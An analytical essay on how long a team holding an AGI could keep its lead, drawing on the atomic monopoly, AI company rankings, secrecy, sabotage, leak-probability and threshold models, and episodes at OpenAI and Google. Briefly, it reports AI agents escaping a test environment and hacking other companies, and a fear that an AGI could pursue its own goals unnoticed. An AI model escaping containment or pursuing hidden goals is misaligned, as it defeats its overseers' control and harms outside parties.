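The United States tested the first atomic bomb, then the most powerful weapon in the world, on 16 July 1945. No other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

Spies helped end the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, gave it more information. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. Espionage couldn't save more time because the programme also needed uranium, of which the country had found very little by 1945, and reactors and plants to turn it into plutonium.

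The Americans overestimated how long they alone would have the atomic bomb. Groves had talked of 20 years. In July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, about four years away.

The United States also had few bombs for much of the period. It had 13 in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later. None was ready to drop, and a trained crew needed about two days to assemble one. Many of the scientists left Los Alamos soon after the war, which slowed production.

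The United States gained little that can be traced to its monopoly on atomic weapons. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade ended in May 1949, after the Western allies had supplied the city by air for almost a year. The monopoly may have discouraged the Soviet Union from attacking Western Europe, but nobody can show that the Soviets would otherwise have attacked.

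Some people wanted the United States to use its advantage while it had one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control of nuclear weapons. Truman didn't make that threat. His forces could not have been sure of winning quickly with so few bombs, and he would have had to start another war soon after the last one.

An AGI could be more useful to its holder than those bombs were. A bomb is useful only for destruction or threats, and it can't help design the next one. An AGI could speed up research, advise on strategy and earn money, and its holder could run many copies once it had the compute. So the monopoly is a poor guide to what an AGI could achieve in four years, but a better guide to how easily a holder can overestimate its lead and how reluctant it may be to use that lead.

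### How long AI companies stay ahead

Today's AI companies hold their leads for weeks or months. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

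Those figures track models rather than companies, so the lead can pass between two models from the same company. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. The differences at the top are also often too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0, while the uncertainty around each score spans more than 11 points. The index therefore shows that several companies are close together, but not that one of them loses an important advantage every seven weeks.

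A more relevant measure for an AGI is how long only one developer has a particular capability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of what it could do, but within weeks OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5.

One test range can't represent every ability, and two models that each finish it once may not be equally reliable. Still, a month or so is much less than the example laboratory's four months, and about as long as its 20 people needed just to act.

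Countries have kept their leads for longer than companies. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. On the same index, it found that open-weight models lagged by four months in early 2026. If the example laboratory's nearest rival is in the same country, the laboratory may have four months in which nobody else has an AGI, while its government may have seven months in which no foreign state has one. This gives a government that wants to use the lead another reason to bring its laboratories under one authority.

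### Keeping the system secret

A team could try to keep sole control of an AGI for longer by telling nobody that it has one. Rivals would then lack the kind of proof that o1 gave DeepSeek that such a system could be built, and a government would not know there was an AGI to take over.

Companies already have new capabilities for some time before they tell the public. In 2025 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, guessed in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that this gap was typically three to nine months. If he is right, public rankings can hide a substantial lead. Two companies that released equally good models on the same day would look level, even if one had had its model for nine months and the other for three.

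Kokotajlo expects the first company with an AGI to keep it secret for longer than that while using it to build better systems. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and an order to stop. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they feared such an order. But he expects the company's leaders to tell the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

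In his 2019 article, he argued that a project would get ahead by hoarding its inventions, and he used to think openness about AGI was harmful because it would intensify the race. By 2025 he had changed his mind. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement would not speed them up much, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway, as the Soviet Union did about the atomic bomb. If so, secrecy would mainly keep the public and legislature of the company's own country from knowing.

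Secrecy would also leave the most important decisions to a few dozen people. Kokotajlo worries most that such a small group would fail to notice if the system were pursuing its own goals. Even if the system obeyed them perfectly, they would have unprecedented power, and he thinks well-intentioned people would be tempted to abuse it.

He doesn't want companies to publish their weights. He proposes that they report what their best internal systems can do, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them, and publish their reasons for thinking the systems are safe. Employees could criticise those reasons in public without asking permission. A team that did all this would still decide who used its AGI, but people who knew what the system could do would see those decisions.

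His claim that an announcement would not speed up rivals is the weakest part of the argument. A company already working as hard as it can may be working on the wrong thing, and it can learn from another team's success what to use its computer chips for. A large state may learn this from its spies, but a smaller competitor probably wouldn't. An announcement would therefore reduce a team's lead over other companies, even if it had little effect on its lead over China.

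Secrecy has practical drawbacks too, since rivals that sell their systems can spend the income on more compute. The example laboratory would struggle to hide the system from its sponsor, whose engineers could see that the laboratory had stopped training but was still running its chips day and night.

### Sabotage by rivals

A country that expects to lose everything to a rival's AGI might not wait for the rival to finish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, others would sabotage the attempt. A rival could start by having insiders spoil training runs, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect it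 to deter states from trying to get far ahead.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had reached a similar conclusion from the premises of the case for racing. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, an American lead would give China a strong reason to act before it was too late, so the race would make a war between great powers more likely.

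Sytsma's simulations offer some support for acting early. When a follower waited until the leader was five times richer and an intelligence explosion occurred, even strong measures against the leader's research and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of runs. Without an intelligence explosion, the same measures worked in 93%. He modelled economic measures rather than attacks, but a government that expected AI to improve itself rapidly could conclude that it had to act while the gap was small.

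Whether it would attack is much less certain. It would have to discover the project in time, and the leader's lead might be shorter than the three to nine months before an announcement. Spies may find out sooner, and large data centres are hard to hide. But a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the machines inside are training an AGI or serving ordinary customers.

A government would also have to believe in the danger strongly enough to risk retaliation from a nuclear power. The United States had four years to destroy the Soviet bomb programme before the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some officials discussed a preventive war, but the government never started one. Officials who doubted that AGI would be decisive would have even less reason to take the risk.

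Sabotage often causes only a delay. The computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, yet Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. An attack on a data centre would do the most damage during training. Once training is over, a team can store the weights in several places and run them wherever it finds enough chips. But a delay of a few months could be enough for a rival only four months behind to catch up.

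The example laboratory can't defend a data centre against a foreign state, and it doesn't even own the building. If it took the threat seriously, it would have to ask its own government for guards, intelligence and perhaps air defence, and explain why it needed them. It might then keep the AGI out of foreign hands for the full four months, but officials would know about the system from the first week.

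## Whether a team can act as one

The 20 people who decide about releases in the example laboratory can use their lead only if the other 980 employees go along with them. They may need the staff to keep a secret, such as the fact that the AGI exists, which a single defector can reveal. They may also need the staff to refuse an order, for example from a sponsor that wants to sell the system at once. A researcher who refuses alone will probably just lose their job, so the staff have to refuse in large numbers.

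A laboratory that prepares to keep a secret tends to get worse at refusing as a group, and vice versa, because a secret is safest among a few people who don't discuss it, but a group refusal depends on many people knowing what their colleagues think.

### How long a secret lasts

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any month, on purpose or by accident, and that one person's leak doesn't make another's more or less likely. The chance of at least one leak among $N$ people in $t$ months is then

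$$P = 1 - 0.999^{Nt}$$

| People who know | Chance of a leak in four months | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 21% |
| 200 | 55% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The 20 could well keep a secret throughout their four-month lead. If the 200 people with access to the weights know it, the odds of keeping it that long are slightly worse than even, and if all 1,000 employees know it, it will almost certainly come out.

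The rate of 0.1% a month is an assumption, and it is roughly 50 times the highest estimate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes studied three secrets that insiders exposed: the American surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each, he calculated the lowest yearly chance of a leak per person consistent with how long the secret lasted. The results ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million. At Grimes's highest rate, a group of 1,000 people would have a 22% chance of a leak within a year.

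Grimes deliberately made the participants look as discreet as possible by counting many people who probably knew nothing. For the FBI scandal he counted 500 staff, although only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of it. With 28 people, his method gives about 0.04% a month, which is much closer to 0.1%. But he used only secrets that came out, and secrets that people kept would have given lower rates.

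Competitors and foreign intelligence services would also pay employees of an AI company for what they know, a temptation that health officials in Alabama didn't face. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers admit that they can't yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working with a foreign intelligence service. The rate of leaks also depends on the secret. Anyone who knows that an AGI exists can reveal it in one sentence, but copying terabytes of weights takes preparation and leaves traces.

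Grimes concludes that secrets last mainly because few people know them, and much less because those people are unusually discreet. In the formula, cutting the number of people by a factor of ten has almost the same effect as making each of them ten times less likely to leak. A laboratory can cut the number in an afternoon by cancelling log-ins, but nobody knows how to make people that much less likely to leak.

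The assumption that people leak independently is harder to defend. Grimes's follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, makes the same assumption and also treats leaking as memoryless, so someone who has kept quiet for ten months is as likely to leak in the eleventh as in the first. But employees share grievances, and if the chief executive dismisses a popular researcher, dozens may become more willing to talk in the same week.

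For a given average rate, this clustering makes it less likely that a secret gets out, because five leaks in one month reveal no more than one leak would. Suppose the laboratory is equally likely to have contented staff, who never leak, or resentful staff, who each have a 0.2% chance of leaking in any month. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 200 people leaks within a year falls from 91% to 50%. This does little to help a team planning to defy its sponsor, because a quarrel over the AGI might itself make the staff resentful.

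The risk may also come almost entirely from one person. If 199 of the 200 would never leak and the last has a 20% chance of doing so each month, the average is again 0.1% and the chance of a leak within a year is 93%. A background check that identified that person would eliminate the risk, whereas vetting achieves very little if all 200 are equally likely to leak.

### How many people it takes to refuse

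Suppose the sponsor orders the laboratory to release its AGI, but the work depends on 100 key researchers and stops if 40 of them refuse. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist recalls an AI expert telling him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He argues that this scarcity gives researchers more power over AI than people assume, and perhaps more than their chief executives have. But he adds that using this power takes effort, and that possibly no single employee can stop a release.

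Acting together is difficult partly because refusing costs much more if it fails. A researcher might have $4 million in unvested shares, which an employer promises to staff who stay for an agreed time and which the researcher would lose if dismissed. If the sponsor dismisses the refusers only when they are too few to stop the work, a refusal with a 10% chance of success costs this researcher $3.6 million on average. With a 90% chance of success, the average cost is $400,000. All 100 researchers could therefore think the order was wrong and still want others to refuse first.

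In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) works out what happens when people wait for each other in this way. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the idea to strikes, where he expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

Suppose the 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 refuses without waiting for anybody. That refusal is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1, and those two refusals are enough for the next. The work stops when the fortieth researcher refuses, and eventually all 100 have refused.

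Now suppose the sponsor offers a slightly better contract to the researcher with a threshold of 1, which raises that threshold to 2. The first researcher still refuses, but everybody else is now waiting for at least two others to refuse, so nobody joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. An outsider would probably conclude that 99 researchers supported the sponsor, but Granovetter warns against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

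The effect depends on whose threshold changes. If the researcher with a threshold of 39 raises it to 40, the refusal stops at 39 people, one short of the number needed. If the researcher with a threshold of 40 raises it to 41, the refusal stops at 40 people, which is enough. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition. If $F(L)$ is the number of people with a threshold of $L$ or less, the movement continues as long as $F(L) > L$. For the researchers to stop the work, this must hold for every $L$ from 0 to 39.

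Strong feelings alone aren't enough. If all 100 researchers had a threshold of 1, everyone would refuse as soon as one person did, but nobody would be first. A group's refusal is harder to stop when it has more people at each threshold than it needs. If two researchers had each threshold from 0 to 49, the sponsor could not stop the refusal by winning over any single person. It would have to win over both of the people willing to start.

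Real people also follow their thresholds less exactly than the people in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko changed the model so that each person's probability of acting rises as the number of others acting approaches their threshold. Someone waiting for one more refuser then joins slightly less than half the time in each round. With this small amount of randomness, changing a single threshold mattered much less, because somebody usually acted before their threshold was reached, and that was enough to bring in the people waiting for one more. Movements sometimes began in groups where everyone's threshold required someone else to act first.

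So a team is probably less fragile than the example of the better contract suggests. But the people in these models face no opponent, whereas a sponsor can immediately fire the first person who refuses and offer everyone else a bonus to stay. This is most likely to work early, when few others have joined the refusal.

The researchers could avoid refusing one at a time by signing a pledge to refuse that takes effect only when 40 people have signed. In the group that stopped at one refuser, exactly 40 people have thresholds of 39 or less. Each of them would be acting with 39 others, so all 40 could sign. The pledge must stay secret until it takes effect, and at the leak rate assumed earlier, 100 researchers would have about a 10% chance of leaking it within a month. The risk is probably higher, since anyone who declined to sign could sell the information to the sponsor.

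### What holds a team together

| | Effect on keeping a secret | Effect on refusing an order |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality terms | Help, because a leaker risks a lawsuit | Hinder, because staff can't explain their objection in public |
| Unvested shares | Help, because people stay and have more to lose | Hinder if refusing would lower the share price, help if it would protect it |
| Compartments, in which each group sees only part of the project | Help, because fewer people know each secret | Hinder, because staff don't know who else objects |
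| Shared conviction, and hiring people who have it | Help while staff think the secret deserves keeping | Help, because many people have low thresholds |
| An outside employer ready to take everyone | Hinders, because the know-how would leave too | Helps greatly, because refusers keep an income |
| Rival offers to individuals | Hinder, because each departure takes knowledge away | Hinder, because people who object can leave instead |
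| Factions and side deals with the sponsor | Hinder, because a losing faction may talk | Hinder, because the sponsor needs only enough people to keep working |

Shares are the most ambiguous of these, because their effect depends on the order. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay, considers a laboratory whose leaders want to pause developing more capable models because of the danger. The researchers who train those models tend to have the highest status and long-standing connections in the company, and they could continue the same work at a competitor. The essay says that if the leaders paused overnight, a staff revolt as large as OpenAI's in 2023 would not be surprising. In the example laboratory, the staff might then unite more readily against the 20 than against the sponsor.

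The essay's remedies are early warning, other projects for the researchers to work on, and several years of paid leave. A reader suggests paying staff mainly in cash, because shares in future profits lose much of their value when a company stops. Paying people to stay idle would at least keep them from speeding up a rival, but the company would have to find the money just after giving up its most promising product.

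Shared conviction becomes harder to maintain as a company grows. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017, 770 in November 2023, and, by a count based on LinkedIn profiles, about 10,500 in July 2026.

### The founders who refused Elon Musk

In 2017 a few people at OpenAI refused to give control of the laboratory to Elon Musk, the co-founder who was funding it. Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI early on, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI was a nonprofit, and its leaders had decided that they would need billions of dollars for compute, so they would have to set up a company that could sell shares. Musk wanted a majority of those shares and to be chief executive. He would have appointed four members of a 12-person board. His fellow founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would have had one seat each, as Bloomberg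 Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted the arrangement. In an email of 20 September 2017, published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever wrote for both of them that it could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once OpenAI was on its way to AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual". They admitted that they had not raised these concerns earlier because they were afraid of losing him, and that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from pressing him on control.

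Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the team made a firm commitment to stay. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, but the team did not want to work there. He left the board in 2018.

The founders had acted against the interest of their sponsor, Musk, and kept him from gaining control. They lost his funding, but OpenAI later found a much larger sponsor in Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion by November 2023. So few people were involved that nobody had to wait for dozens of others to act. Even so, Brockman and Sutskever did not object until a day after considering their final commitment to Musk's terms.

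OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection may favour its side. Musk told jurors in 2026 that he had meant his majority to shrink quickly, and he wrote much the same about his initial control in a September 2017 email. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### The departures that formed Anthropic

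After a later disagreement at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. He and six former colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that put more emphasis on safety. Kokotajlo sees this as part of a pattern. In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, he says that Musk, Altman and Sutskever started OpenAI because they feared Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator, and that some of their own staff then split off to form Anthropic.

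Anthropic's founders acted against the interests of OpenAI and Microsoft. They started their own company and raised $124 million in its first large funding round, but they had no say over GPT-3, which many of them had helped build. OpenAI kept the model and had already licensed it to Microsoft. Each of these splits also created another competitor, which made it less likely that anyone would gain a long lead.

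A walkout can also make a later refusal at the old company less likely, because the people who leave over a principle are often those who would have refused first. If the seven researchers with thresholds from 0 to 6 leave the group of 100, each of the other 93 is waiting for at least seven colleagues to refuse, so nobody does.

### The revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part. He later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year,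 according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman returned after five days, with a largely new board.

In those few days, the pressures that usually deter employees from refusing instead encouraged them to refuse. Microsoft told employees that it would hire all of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by PYMNTS, so nobody who signed risked unemployment. Other companies also wanted to hire them, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) names Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, among the keenest.

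The staff were also about to sell shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading an offer to buy them that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money, according to Fortune (2023). Thrive still planned to go ahead if Altman came back, as South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports. An employee with $2 million of shares to sell therefore had a strong reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture capital firms, which the report does not name, had helped to draft the letter.

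The employees defied the directors, who had the legal power to run OpenAI, but they acted in line with the sponsors' interests. Investors wanted Altman back, and Microsoft mainly wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's technology. The episode is good evidence that nearly all of a company's staff can unite within a weekend when its sponsors offer them jobs and money for doing so, but weak evidence that staff could refuse a sponsor. If Microsoft had backed the board, the signatories would have had to look for other employers and might have lost their share sale.

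Nobody had to carry out the threat either, and signing became safer as more people signed. More than 500 people had signed by the time of Fortune's report that Monday, and soon refusing to sign took more courage than signing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI also used shares to keep former employees quiet. William Saunders, who worked there for three years, describes agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they said anything negative about the company. The shares could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current employees and refused to negotiate over them. Saunders feared that the company could dismiss a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then use such an agreement to stop that person from telling the public or the government why.

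Kokotajlo left in 2024 without signing, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI withdrew them and released most former employees from their promises. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

The people who objected acted against the company's interest and got most of what they wanted without a strike or hundreds of signatures. They needed only a few people willing to reveal the terms. When publicity is enough to change a decision, staff benefit from how easily secrets leak. Leaks help them less when the sponsor doesn't care what the public thinks, or when the order itself is secret.

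Saunders also took part in a quieter protest while OpenAI was drafting its framework for dangerous capabilities. A senior executive had asked whether the company might want to release a system in the most dangerous category. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release systems in the top two categories unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company adopted one. The chief executive still made the final decision and could overrule the safety advisers. Many, perhaps all, of the people who had spoken up later left OpenAI, so the company lost the staff most likely to object the next time.

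### Protests over military work

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew its contract when it expired the following year, and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

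The staff had acted against the interest of their employer, which hoped for more military business, and won. Those involved made up less than 5% of Google's workforce, so a movement can succeed without a large share of the staff. But the existing contract was tiny compared with Google's income, and giving it up probably cost less than a long dispute with engineers whom competitors wanted to hire. The programme continued with other suppliers. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles, which shows how much the victory depended on continued pressure from staff.

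A similar protest in February 2026 achieved less. While the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged their leaders to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signatories thought officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

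That reading of the threshold problem is sound, since people can't act on a threshold of 200 if they can't see whether 200 others have joined. The letter let them see that, but its signatories had not promised to stop work. Altman said that OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon respected the same two limits, so the staff may have influenced its wording, but they did not stop their company from taking Anthropic's place.

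The Manhattan Project scientists who petitioned President Truman fared worse, because the Army could hold back their petition until it no longer mattered. An AI company can still ignore a letter from its employees, even though it can't easily stop them from publishing it.

### Meta's recruitment in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta showed how a rich company could break up a rival's team by hiring its members one at a time. It approached researchers at OpenAI, Google and other companies for a new superintelligence laboratory. The Brookings article, written early that year, had put the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. In June Altman said that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people could get that much, and not as a single upfront payment.

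Several well-known OpenAI researchers accepted, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the new laboratory's chief scientist. They acted against their employer's interest, but each gained money and a position. OpenAI responded by raising pay, so some of those who stayed also benefited. Neither group got any say over what a company would do with an AGI.

A sponsor facing a refusal could use the same method. To keep the number of refusers below 40, it would need 61 of the 100 key researchers to keep working. At $100 million each, that would cost $6.1 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Paying only the one researcher whose threshold mattered would cost far less, if the sponsor could identify that person.

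Not everyone will change jobs for money. Meta reportedly approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and at first none of them accepted. They had recently chosen to work together and owned part of the company. But one of its co-founders left for Meta that October.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200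 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

| Company | Share of employees who had signed by 28 July | Signatories | Employees, by LinkedIn count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | About 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | About 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | About 10,200 |

These figures come from a tally that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They probably understate support among the people whose refusal would matter most, because senior researchers were much more likely to sign than other employees. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's Shengjia Zhao.

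Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so their staff could sign it without defying their employers. That made signing fairly safe, although almost a quarter of the first signatories still withheld their names. It also makes the number of signatures a poor guide to how many would disobey. Researchers can sign a request to the government and still go on training more capable models.

Two leading companies quickly supported the signatories' proposal, which many executives might once have avoided. The signatories had not asked for a slowdown and did not get one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training that month, but that Altman attributed the pause to a security breach in which the company's own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies.

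The signatories explained that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Companies therefore face the same threshold problem as researchers, and an agreement between them would solve it. Even if the whole staff of one laboratory acted together, they could stop only that laboratory. The example laboratory's rival would still finish its AGI four months later. The signatories also wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, a sponsor may no longer need 61 researchers, or any, to continue the work.

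## Whether staff keep any power once AI does the research

A sponsor had to keep 61 of its 100 key researchers at work to override a refusal by the group, because only people could do the research. If AI systems could do it, the sponsor would need hardly anyone beyond a few people to direct the systems.

Staff usually own neither the model nor the computers, so most of their influence comes from what the sponsor would lose if they stopped work. Automating the research reduces that loss and also shifts power within the team. In the example laboratory, the 20 people who decide on releases could use the AGI to carry on without the other 980, and the sponsor could use it to carry on without any of the 1,000. In either case, power moves to whoever can instruct the systems and keep the machines running.

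An AGI can by definition do nearly all cognitive work, so in principle it could replace the researchers as soon as they finish it. The sponsor might still need them if it had too few chips to run enough copies, or if nobody else could tell a good result from a bad one. But staff could also lose much of their influence before the AGI is finished, while AI does only part of the research.

### How many people have to refuse

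Suppose a laboratory has to stop work if it falls to 60% of its research capacity or less. AI supplies a share $a$ of the capacity, the staff supply the rest in equal parts, and a fraction $r$ of the staff refuse to work. The remaining capacity is $1-(1-a)r$, so a refusal stops the laboratory only if

$$r \ge \frac{0.4}{1-a}$$

When people do all the research, 40% of them have to refuse for a refusal to be effective. The figure rises to 54% when AI supplies 26% of the research capacity, and to 80% when it supplies half. When AI supplies 60%, all staff have to refuse, and above that even a refusal by all of them is not enough.

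A refusal that needs more people can stall at more points while researchers wait for each other, and the sponsor can defeat it for less money. If AI supplies half the research capacity, the sponsor needs only 21 of the 100 researchers to keep working, instead of 61. At $100 million each, it would pay $2.1 billion instead of $6.1 billion.

The formula assumes that AI takes over a share of a fixed amount of work, but AI might instead add to what the staff already do. If AI supplies 26% of a larger total, the laboratory has about 135% of its old capacity. A sponsor that would accept anything above 60% of the old output could then continue until 75% of the staff refused. The sponsor might not accept so little, since a rival with similar AI would also be working faster.

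Staff keep far more power if part of the work still requires a person. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on every project, but a person has to check each result before the next experiment can start. If 40% of the staff refuse to check results, the laboratory finishes 40% fewer projects, however quickly the AI does the rest.

| AI's share of the work | Staff who must refuse if AI replaces human work | If AI adds to it and the sponsor accepts the old pace | If a person must check every result |
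|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 26% | 54% | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | No refusal is enough | 40% |
| 90% | No refusal is enough | No refusal is enough | 40% |

So far Anthropic looks most like the last column. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

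But waiting doesn't prove that the agents need an expert. An agent that finishes in two minutes and then waits eight for its user to come back from a meeting also spends 80% of its time waiting. And a sponsor could drop some of the checks during a dispute and accept worse or more dangerous results.

### How far automation has gone

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.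 Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and it notes that its own models did the rating.

OpenAI reported that people still intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Neither figure measures how easily a company could replace its staff. The 26% is work that somebody supervised, and it would shrink if the supervisors left and weren't replaced. So the 54% in the table is not the share of Anthropic's staff who would have to refuse today. OpenAI's figure includes both interventions that only an expert could make and ones that any engineer could make, and only the first kind gives the expert bargaining power. A laboratory could measure replaceability more directly by sending randomly chosen researchers on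 leave for a month and recording how much its progress slowed.

Some figures in Anthropic's prospectus make its staff look dispensable. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's internal use of Claude has been worth more each month since April, at the prices customers pay, than its spending on personnel. But that comparison leaves out pay in shares, which can be most of a leading researcher's earnings, and Anthropic doesn't pay its own list prices.

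According to the same filing, Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Some of those jobs were in sales and support, but the company was also hiring more technical staff. It evidently still thought more engineers were worth paying for, even if they spent their days directing Claude.

Automation has affected junior staff first. Their share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on particular technical skills. If this continues, a laboratory will depend on fewer people, and each will matter more. A smaller group could organise a refusal more easily, but its members would also have the most shares to lose, and the sponsor would have fewer people to win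 over.

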